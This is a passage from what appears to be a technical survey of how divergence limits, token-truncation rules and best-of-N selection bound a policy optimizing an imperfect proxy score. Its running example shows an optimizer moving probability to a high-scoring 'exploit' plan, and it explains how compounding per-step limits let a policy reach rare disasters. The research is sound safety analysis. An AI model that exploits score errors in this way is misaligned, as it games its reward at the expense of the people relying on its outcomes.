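The same difference appears in the divergence needed to make an event certain. For an event with probability *p* under the trusted distribution, *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) gives this as ln(1/*p*) in KL and 1/*p* − 1 in chi-squared. For a one-in-a-million event, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999,999. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write in *Correlated Proxies* that as an option's log-ratio grows, its KL penalty grows linearly and its chi-squared penalty exponentially. They recommend chi-squared for this reason, and so do Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

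The *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures with an adjustable order α, lie between KL and a ratio cap. They are based on the average of higher powers of the ratio. If the divergence of some order α above 1 is kept below a fixed limit, *P* is at most a constant times *p* raised to the power (α − 1)/α. Order 2 corresponds to chi-squared and gives the square root of *p*. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the limit becomes a ratio cap. As α falls towards 1, the measure approaches KL and the exponent falls to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) uses this family to bound the probabilities of rare events, and finds that the upper bound allows any probability up to 1 once the new distribution is too far from the old one.

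These formulas limit successes as well as harms. If a brilliant solution has a base probability of one in a million, a chi-squared limit of 99 keeps its probability after optimization below about 1%. Tightening the limit therefore restricts rare successes as much as equally rare disasters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the same average ratio to measure how well a base covers good answers.

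### Impossible events and total variation

If an event has probability zero under the base, a ratio cap keeps it at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. A finite limit on KL or chi-squared divergence does too, because giving the event any probability would make either divergence infinite. A KL budget therefore fully prevents events that are impossible under the base, even though it is a poor defence against rare ones.

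The protection KL divergence gives depends on the order of the two distributions. The reversed divergence, KL(*p* ‖ π), averages over what the base does, so it doesn't count options that only the new policy chooses. With a limit of 1 nat, up to 63% of the new policy's choices could be ones the base never makes.

Total variation gives no such protection in either order. Moving 10% of the probability to an action the base never takes produces the same total variation as moving it to a common one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if an agent maximizes its expected score subject to a limit on total variation from the base, the only actions it makes more likely than the base did are those that are optimal according to the score.

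The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best-scoring agent within the limit raised the probability of a suboptimal action above its base level. It could then move a little of that extra probability to an optimal action. Taking probability from the suboptimal action brings the agent closer to the base, and adding it to the optimal action moves the agent away by no more than that, so it still satisfies the limit. But its expected score is now higher, which contradicts the assumption that its score was already the best possible.

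In the running example, a total variation limit of 0.1 leads the agent to move 10 percentage points of probability from the ordinary plan to the exploit. The good plan, which the score ranks correctly, gains nothing. The theorem holds even if the base is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where score-optimal behaviour is itself dangerous, and in those cases a total variation limit is about the worst choice available.

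Total variation is more useful when no single outcome can be very bad. If losses always lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.1 keeps the average loss from rising by more than 0.1. That limit may be acceptable for a benchmark score, but not for an action that can cause a loss of 1,000.

### Limits that apply to each step

So far the limit has applied to one choice. Many systems make hundreds of choices in a row and limit each one separately, and these limits multiply or add up.

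Language models write one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced a rule, usually known as top-*p* sampling, that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%, and then scales those probabilities up so that they sum to 1. With a 90% share, each kept token becomes at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely as before. Over 100 tokens, these factors can multiply to (1/0.9)<sup>100</sup>, or about 38,000, so a 100-token text with a base probability of one in a million could appear almost 4% of the time.

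Most texts stay far below this maximum. When the model is almost certain of the next token, that token alone may hold 99% of the probability, so the factor for that step is only about 1.01. Any text that contains an excluded token has its probability set to zero. The rule therefore forbids most texts and makes some of the others much more likely.

The factors can also reverse which of two texts is more likely. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compare the usual method with one that excludes the same tokens but rescales whole texts once at the end, which preserves the relative probabilities of the surviving texts. With a 90% share, the KL divergence between the two methods is at most ln(1/0.9) per token, or about 10.5 nats over 100 tokens. They also prove that for some models the divergence grows in proportion to the length of the text.

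Larger caps compound much faster. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular decisions in a row, each of which the base makes half the time. The base causes the disaster about once in a million runs, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. A policy that may double the probability of any decision can make all 20 with certainty, and so cause the disaster on every run without doing anything unusual at any single step.

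The same thing can happen across separate conversations. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' ratio cap on every prompt and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The user sends a fixed series of prompts, and each answer reveals a few bits of the data. With a cap of 2, for instance, the safe model might answer a yes-or-no prompt at random while the capped model always answers correctly. With enough of these answers, the user can reconstruct the whole text.

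The KL divergence over a whole run equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a limit of 0.1 nats per step allows 10 nats over 100 steps, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%. A total variation limit of 0.1 per step allows the distance over 100 steps to reach 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or 99.997%, which is no limit in practice.

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measured this effect by running two token-selection rules with shared random draws, so that both produced the same text until the first draw on which they disagreed. On grade-school maths problems, 73% of the pairs had diverged within 256 tokens and 93.5% within 1,024. To guarantee that two rules differ by at most 0.1 on any score between 0 and 1 over 1,024 tokens, the paper's bound requires the shares of probability they keep to agree to about one part in 10,000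 per token on average. Yet the answers were about equally good. Wherever the paper measured both the bound and the difference in accuracy, the difference was at most 2.4% of what the bound allowed. The bound covers the case where a policy puts all of its permitted deviation into raising the probability of one event. Nothing pushes two sampling rules to do that, but optimization pushes a policy to do it if the event scores highly.

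### A limit per step or per episode

A limit on the whole episode, meaning one complete run of a task, avoids the compounding, as does quantilizing once over whole plans. *p* is then the base's probability of causing the harm at any point in the episode. If the base has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it at each of 1,000 steps, *p* is about one in a thousand, and a cap of 100 allows a probability of harm of up to about 10%.

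An episode limit has a different weakness, because the agent can use it all on one decision. Under an episode cap of 100, a policy can always make a choice that the base makes 1% of the time, as long as it stays close to the base elsewhere. A per-step cap of 2 would allow that choice only 2% of the time. A designer can use both limits, since the per-step limit protects better against a single irreversible act and the episode limit protects better against harm that builds up through many ordinary-looking steps.

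Per-token averages can be misleading because the agent doesn't have to use its KL budget evenly. A budget of 10 nats for a 256-token conversation averages only about 0.04 nats per token, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can imitate the base at first and save its budget for later. They advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

When actions change the situation, small deviations can also have large effects. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy includes the insulin's cost. One policy stayed close to the base policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty strength they tried, a KL penalty on actions gave a median true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's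 −72,600. A KL penalty on how often the policy visited each combination of state and action gave −48,900.

### Where a small *p* comes from

All of these bounds depend on *p*, but they don't establish that *p* is small. Testing can rule out only fairly common harms. If the base causes no harm in 1,000 independent trials, *p* could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a ratio cap of 100 would then allow a 30% chance of harm. Showing that *p* is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without harm.

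Prinster and colleagues choose the cap from data. They record how often a safe policy breaks a rule, reweight those records to estimate how often a bolder policy would break it, and choose a cap that keeps the risk below a level the user sets. This works well for failures that are common enough to appear in the records, such as a proposed protein that nobody can make, but a few thousand records can't support a limit of one in a million.

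Sometimes there is a better argument than counting. Vyas and colleagues expect a model that has never seen a long text to reproduce it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the text's length. This doesn't hold when the prompt includes the text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will then copy it too, so *p* is close to 1 and every bound allows the copying.

The relevant *p* is also the probability that the system's base gives an event, which can differ from the probability for the person it imitates. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a base that learns by predicting a trusted person's actions. In unfamiliar situations, such a base can give substantial probability to things the person would never do, so an event whose true probability is zero may start with a *p* well above one in a million.

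## Cutting off unlikely tokens in text generation

Errors in a learned distribution cause problems in text generation even when there is no score to optimize. To choose each token, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before applying softmax, the program can divide every logit by a number *T*, called the *temperature*. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution.

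Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a language model can sample any of tens of thousands of tokens at each step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* calls the least likely of these the "unreliable tail". Each token in the tail is improbable, but together they get too much probability. If nonsense tokens together have a 1% chance of being sampled at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

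The tail of unlikely tokens comes from training. A model's loss on each token in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model therefore learns to give almost every token at least a little probability.

One bad token can also spoil what follows. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show this with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from its training text. They mixed some probability for every word in the vocabulary into the model's predictions. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training, it had no counts for the new context, and its text turned into nonsense.

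### Three cutoff rules

The usual remedy is to set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and scale up the rest so that they sum to 1. Three rules for choosing the tokens to keep are common:

- *Top-k* keeps the *k* most likely tokens.
- *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction α of the most likely token's.

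*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and recommends an α between 0.05 and 0.1. The table applies the rules to a peaked distribution over six tokens (with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01) and to a flat one over 100 tokens (with probability 0.01 each).

| Rule | Kept from the peaked distribution | Kept from the flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
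| Top-k, *k* = 3 | 3 tokens, 85% of the probability | 3 tokens, 3% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | all 6 tokens, 100% | 40 tokens, 40% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 4 tokens, 95% | 90 tokens, 90% |
| Min-p, α = 0.05 | 5 tokens, 99% | all 100 tokens, 100% |

No value of *k* suits both distributions. With *k* = 3, top-k discards 97 tokens from the flat distribution that are as likely as the three it keeps, and with *k* = 40 it removes nothing from the peaked distribution. Top-p adapts better but still discards ten of the flat distribution's tokens. Min-p keeps all 100 because they are equally likely. In the peaked distribution, its cutoff is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which removes only the last token.

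Of these rules, only top-p has a fixed limit on how much it can raise a token's probability, which is a factor of 1/*p*. If 100 tokens are equally likely, top-k with *k* = 3 makes each surviving token about 33 times as likely as before. Min-p can raise a probability even more. If one token has a probability of 1% and all the others fall just below the cutoff of 0.05%, that token becomes certain, a 100-fold increase.

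About a dozen rules for cutting off unlikely tokens are in use. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that nearly all of them keep the most likely tokens and differ only in how many they keep. One exception is locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens that are about as surprising as the average. In Khanbayov and Kurban's logs, it dropped the most likely token at 8.8% of steps.

### What a cutoff can guarantee

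Hewitt and colleagues treat truncation as an attempt to recover the support of the true distribution, meaning the words that could really come next. They model the network's output as a mixture:

*p*(*x*) = λ × *p*<sub>true</sub>(*x*) + (1 − λ) × *u*(*x*)

Here *u* is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform, and λ is close to 1. A word outside the true support gets all its probability from the smoothing part, so its probability is small. Suppose λ is at least 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 words, and *u* gives no word more than 1.5 times its equal share. A word outside the support then has a probability of at most 0.2 × 1.5/50,000, or six in a million, so any word with a higher probability must belong to the true support.

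By this standard, top-p often cuts too much. For a text that starts with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with *p* = 0.95 excludes every other surname. A fixed probability cutoff can exclude many reasonable words after "The", because thousands of words could follow and most of them have tiny probabilities.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose *eta-sampling*, which drops a token only if its probability is below both a fixed level, about 0.0009, and a second level that falls as the distribution flattens. In the flat example the second level is 0.0003, so all 100 tokens survive. Human judges found long documents generated this way more plausible than those generated with earlier rules. The second level depends on the assumption that flat distributions contain less smoothing, which the authors call probably their most tenuous.

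Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove without assuming a mixture that a probability threshold can exclude every token whose true probability is zero. They assume that the model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than δ, so it gives each token at least a share *s* = e<sup>−δ</sup> of its true probability. Since the true probabilities of the possible tokens sum to 1, the model gives those tokens at least *s* in total, which leaves at most 1 − *s* for any impossible token. Keeping only tokens with a model probability above 1 − *s* therefore excludes all the impossible ones.

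This condition is very hard to meet. In the peaked example, the min-p cutoff of 0.025 is safe if the model gives every token at least 97.5% of its true probability. In the flat example, the cutoff is 0.0005, and the required share rises to 99.95%. Real models are unlikely to be that accurate for every token, so the theorem explains why cutting the tail helps but doesn't guarantee that the cutoffs people use are safe.

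The guarantee also has a drawback, because a cutoff high enough to exclude every impossible token will usually exclude some good ones. If the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no cutoff can exclude the bad one and keep the good one. Finlayson and colleagues partly get around this by using a known source of error. A network computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. Their experimental method identifies tokens whose probability could come from this limitation, and can reject a token while keeping a less likely one. In pilot tests, it did better than ordinary cutoffs when generation stayed close to the most likely tokens.

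### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows in which the next word should be "light". Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. At temperature 3, top-p allows "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

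Raising the temperature also weakens min-p if the program applies temperature first. A token then passes when its original probability is at least α<sup>*T*</sup> times that of the top token. With α = 0.1 and *T* = 3, the cutoff is one thousandth of the top token's original probability.

On grade-school maths problems at a temperature of 1.5, the model Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, however, top-p scored slightly higher, with 36.1% against 35.2%.

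Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the general claim. The original human study had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all those collected. Schaeffer and colleagues included them and ran 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p. They used only the half of the study with settings meant to produce more diverse text. Five comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one still did after they corrected for the number of tests. From the tests in which a language model judged the writing, the original paper had reported the better of two results for min-p and the worse of two for top-p.

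They also repeated the maths test on nine models with 31 temperatures and six settings for each cutoff rule, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. When every rule was tuned with the same number of attempts, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a second prompt format, min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues cite independent replications at medium to high temperatures and a new human study of their own, which they say reinforces their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in the new study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

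A later experiment largely reconciles the two sides. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models under identical conditions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 with no cutoff, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice benchmark, mostly because their answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. The other seven lost at most 10 points.

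La Rosa then compared plain sampling with min-p, top-p, top-k and a fourth rule. On the fragile models tested, every rule improved accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the stable models, no rule clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, which are typical settings. The largest observed gain there was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per benchmark, the data can't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Min-p's advantage at high temperatures is therefore real, but other cutoff rules share much of it, and it mostly repairs damage that the high temperature caused.

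### Why the most probable text is often bad

Even if improbable tokens cause trouble, the most probable text is not always the best. Translation programs usually approximate the search for the most probable translation with *beam search*, which extends a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. Beam search had missed it for more than half of the sentences, which often helped, because the most probable translation was frequently empty.

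A model's token probabilities can work well for filtering out unlikely tokens but give a terrible result when a program maximizes them. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, a program that looks for the most probable translation would choose the empty one over the good one. A program that samples would produce the empty translation only once in a thousand attempts, and min-p would never produce it, because 0.001 is far below 5% of 0.7.

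More thorough searching can make translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an English–German system whose quality peaked when beam search kept ten candidates and fell when it kept more, as the translations became too short. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty output ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be repetitive. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for text written by people. *Greedy decoding*, which chooses the most likely token at each step, can still work well for tasks with one correct answer. But a text generator that searches for the best output usually needs a score other than probability alone.

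### Optimizing inside a plausibility set

Li and colleagues supply such a score by comparing a large language model, the *expert*, with a small one, the *amateur*. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so a token that the expert likes much more than the amateur is often a good choice. The score is

ln *p*<sub>expert</sub>(*x*) − ln *p*<sub>amateur</sub>(*x*).

A search for the highest total score considers only tokens that the expert model gives at least α = 0.1 times the probability of its most likely token. Min-p, which came later, uses the same formula, and a similar cutoff appears in offline reinforcement learning. The expert is the base distribution, the difference between the two models is the proxy score, and the tokens that pass the cutoff form the plausibility set.

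The score is unreliable when both probabilities are tiny, because a ratio of two tiny numbers can be huge. Suppose three candidates have these probabilities:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Informative | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Odd | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 6.91 |

Without the constraint, the odd token scores highest by a wide margin, although the expert assigns it one-fiftieth the probability of the common one. Li and colleagues call this a *false positive*. The cutoff of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 removes it, so the informative token has the highest score. However, the cutoff depends on the expert's confidence. If the expert's most likely token had a probability of only 0.08, the cutoff would be 0.008, and the odd token would remain and score highest.

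One false positive was "NetMessage", in a passage where the correct next token was "1961". The expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but the amateur gave it far less, so it had the highest score. The constraint also prevents the opposite mistake, in which a correct token scores too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is close to zero and many bad tokens beat it. The constraint keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, and no token except "orn" can reach that.

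Li and colleagues tested the method on news, Wikipedia articles and stories. On average, human judges preferred its coherence 2.6 times as often as that of top-p sampling. When they removed the constraint and maximized the score over all tokens, the output's measured similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Contrast or constraint?

The constraint is clearly necessary for this method, but it could also cause some of the gains people attribute to the contrast. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this in models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't there, an error called *hallucination*. Several methods try to reduce it by using the same model as both expert and amateur and handicapping the amateur. *Visual contrastive decoding*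 adds noise to the amateur's image, and *self-introspective decoding* leaves the amateur only the least important parts of the image.

The main control kept the cutoff of 0.1 but removed the contrast, so the program sampled from the plausible tokens. The table shows the percentage of captions for 500 images that mentioned an object that was not in the image.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
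|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective contrast with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint alone did better than visual contrast on all three models, so adding that contrast seems to have undone part of the gain. The constraint alone also beat self-introspective contrast on two models. On the third, LLaVA, it did 1.6 points worse, but this could easily be chance, since a percentage near 50 measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2 points. Greedy decoding did best on all three models.

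Bendre and colleagues argue that the constraint helps because it makes sampling more like greedy decoding. On LLaVA, the overlap in vocabulary between sampled and greedy answers rose from 0.34 with no cutoff to 0.97 when the cutoff equalled the top probability. At the usual cutoff of 0.1, the overlap was only 0.41, so the answers were still far from identical.

Another control kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for visual contrast and hardly changed for the self-introspective version. Noise contains no information about the image, so the contrast apparently contributed nothing useful here.

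The explanation is different for yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where the visual contrast mostly made the model readier to say "yes", whatever the image showed. Greedy decoding answered 85.5% of 9,000 questions correctly, and three contrastive methods scored between 85.0% and 85.9%. Adding one fixed number to the model's preference for "yes" on every question raised accuracy to 86.9%, though this is somewhat inflated because Bendre and colleagues picked the number that worked best on these questions. The visual contrast also pushed the model further towards "yes" on 96.5% of the questions where "yes" was already the wrong answer.

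Contrast may still help in some settings. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) studied text models that pass their internal state through the same layers many times. It used an early pass as the amateur and the last pass as the expert, with the same kind of constraint. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 33.2% to 36.6% for one model and from 78.7% to 81.1% for another. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most plausible token, so a shift towards greedy decoding can't explain the gains. The paper reported the best setting for each method, which may make the gains look somewhat larger than they would be in ordinary use.

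### Harmful text can be highly plausible

All these cutoffs are meant to correct errors in the model's probabilities, and they do little about harmful text that is likely under the model. Finlayson and colleagues take the "true" distribution to be the one that internet text comes from, which includes plenty of insults, scams and dangerous instructions. Such text is therefore in the support that truncation is meant to recover. If an insult has a 30% chance of coming next in an angry exchange, top-p and min-p at their usual settings will keep it, and the rescaling may make it slightly more likely. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that min-p could make harmful content more fluent and call for content filtering.

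Designers can instead try to reduce harm through the score. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) run the same model with two prompts, one encouraging a desired behaviour, such as harmlessness, and the other encouraging the opposite. They then favour tokens that are more likely under the first prompt, and report improvements on a safety benchmark. But a score can only rank the tokens that a cutoff leaves. If a model assigns 99% probability to the next word of a dangerous answer, a relative cutoff of 0.1 removes every alternative, including the first word of a refusal.

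## Picking the best of several samples

A program can also use a score to choose among whole answers instead of single tokens. *Best-of-N* sampling draws *N* outputs independently from the base model, scores each one, usually with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The method needs no extra training and works even when the user has no access to the base model's internals.

### The cap and the divergence

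Best-of-N can return an output only if it has drawn that output at least once. An output with base probability *p* appears among *N* draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is at most *Np*. Best-of-N therefore satisfies a ratio cap of *N*, and an event with base probability *p* happens with probability at most *Np*. The same cap holds for any rule that returns one of the *N* draws.

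*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each output when no two outputs have the same score. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than *x*, and *F*<sub>−</sub>(*x*) the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-N then returns *x* with probability *F*(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup> − *F*<sub>−</sub>(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is the chance that every draw scores no higher than *x*, minus the chance that every draw scores lower.

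Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which many papers state as its exact value. If the base is a fair coin and heads scores higher than tails, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *N* increases. The formula is accurate when every output is rare. For example, if no output has a probability above one in a million, it is off by at most 0.02 nats at *N* = 100.

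Under that condition, best-of-100 compares with a 0.01-quantilizer as follows. The chi-squared figure for best-of-100 uses a bound from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024).

| | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 99 |
| Chance that the output is in the base's top 1% by score | 63% | 100% |
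| Chance of outscoring a random base output | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The quantilizer makes every output in the top 1% exactly 100 times likelier. Best-of-100 makes only the very highest-scoring outputs 100 times likelier, and those at the 99th percentile about 37 times likelier. Best-of-100 therefore stays closer to the base distribution on average, but protects equally well against a rare exploit with the highest score.

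### Why more samples can make the result worse

The cap loosens as *N* grows. In the running example, best-of-N finds the good plan quickly, and further draws mostly raise the chance of finding the exploit. The expected true value rises from 1.2 at *N* = 1 to 2.3 at *N* = 10 and peaks at 2.94 at *N* = 50. It then falls to 2.0 at *N* = 1,000 and −7 at *N* = 10,000, even though the expected proxy score keeps rising.

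Real models can show the same pattern. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that for three base models tested on grade-school maths problems, the score of the chosen answer rose with *N*, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The score alone is therefore not enough to choose *N*, and the paper proposes a way to estimate best-of-N's true performance at different values of *N*.

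Huang and colleagues analyse how much is lost. They compare a method's average true reward with that of some better policy, such as one that always answers correctly. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on the base's own outputs, ε². Their *coverage coefficient* is

*C* = the average, under the better policy, of (its probability for the output) / (the base's probability).

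A larger *C* means worse coverage. If the base answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the better policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, then every ratio is 20 and so is *C*. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √(*C*ε²) on some problems, however many outputs it draws.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short by at most

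*C*/*N* + √(*N*ε²).

The first term reflects the risk that none of the samples is good enough, which shrinks as *N* grows. The second term comes from the cap, because if no output becomes more than *N* times likelier, the mean squared error on the chosen outputs can be up to *N* times as large as on ordinary ones. For instance, suppose the reward model's only mistake is to give the highest score to a worthless output with a base probability of 1 in 10,000. The mean squared error is about 0.0001, but best-of-10,000 returns that output 63% of the time.

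The best choice of *N* balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of about (*C*ε²)<sup>1/3</sup>. If *C*ε² is 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.1, while the theoretical minimum is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where no choice of *N* removes this gap.

Best-of-N does much better if the *largest* ratio between the better policy and the base is small, not just the average. With a well-chosen *N*, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. The maths question above meets this condition, since every ratio is 20. But for open-ended text, the largest ratio can be exponentially greater than the average.

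### Inference-time pessimism

*Pessimism* means scoring an option by a low estimate when evidence about it is thin. Huang and colleagues get a similar effect by penalizing chi-squared divergence, which is much stricter than KL about rare outputs. Their algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, has a setting β for the strength of the penalty, and works as follows:

1. Draw *N* outputs from the base and score them.
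2. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and choose λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a batch of *N* draws in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra draw if the program accepts none.

The third step is *rejection sampling*, which produces each output with probability proportional to its base probability times its weight. The resulting distribution maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. When scores lie between 0 and *R*, no weight can exceed about *R*/β + 1. The weight is also the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability, so the cap on this ratio now depends on β instead of *N*.

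In the running example with β = 0.2, the exploit gets a weight of about 495, and the expected true value settles at about 2.5 however many plans the program draws. Best-of-N averages about −631 at *N* = 1,000,000. With a well-chosen β, the algorithm matches the theoretical minimum shortfall up to a constant factor. The right β depends on *C* and ε, which the user generally doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school maths, competition maths and college-level questions, using several small language models and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on the school maths problems, with *N* = 8,192.

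| Base model | Weakest reward model: best-of-N | Weakest reward model: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N | ArmoRM: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model at 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N made every base model less accurate than taking a single sample, while pessimism slightly improved all four. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model, best-of-N did better than pessimism throughout. Huang and colleagues examined one problem closely and found that ArmoRM scored its highest-rated wrong answer below its highest-rated right one. On that problem, drawing more samples couldn't hurt, and pessimism only made less use of a good score.

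The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because it used the best β for each case but fixed *N* at a very large value. When Huang and colleagues tuned *N* as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong and the theory predicts that a tuned best-of-N will do well.

### Average reward or win rate?

Adam Block, one of Huang's co-authors, later defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). He and Sriraman argue that the average true reward often means little for chat or creative writing, because people only say which of two answers they prefer. They instead use the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen output beats a random output from the base, with ties counting half. By this measure, best-of-N with a tuned *N* is optimal up to a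 logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be much worse.

This result is useful for assessing ordinary quality but of little use for assessing the risk of rare disasters, because the win rate counts a catastrophic answer as just one loss. In the running example, best-of-10,000 has a win rate of about 94%, barely below the 95% of an agent that always picks the good plan, but its expected true value is −7.

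Best-of-N can still exploit errors in the score under this measure if *N* is too large. To address this, Sriraman and Block use the sampled version of a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*, which draws *N* outputs and returns one at random from the top *N*/*M*, rounded up. Drawing more outputs then brings the program closer to the exact quantilizer, while the cap stays at *M*. Sriraman and Block nonetheless expect plain best-of-N to remain more popular, because their version performs similarly and *M* also needs tuning.

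### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-N* chooses among the *N* draws at random, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>score/*t*</sup>. The choice is almost always the top-scoring draw when *t* is small and nearly uniform when *t* is large. With many draws, the result approaches the policy that maximizes the average score minus *t* times the KL divergence.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, place soft best-of-N and pessimism at two ends of a scale. Suppose two answers score 0.5 and 1, and *t* is 0.1. Soft best-of-N prefers the better answer by a factor of 148. Hsu and colleagues' version of pessimism, whose weights grow linearly with the score, prefers it by a factor of only 1.8. Their method uses weights of

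(1 + (α − 1) × score/*t*)<sup>1/(α − 1)</sup>,

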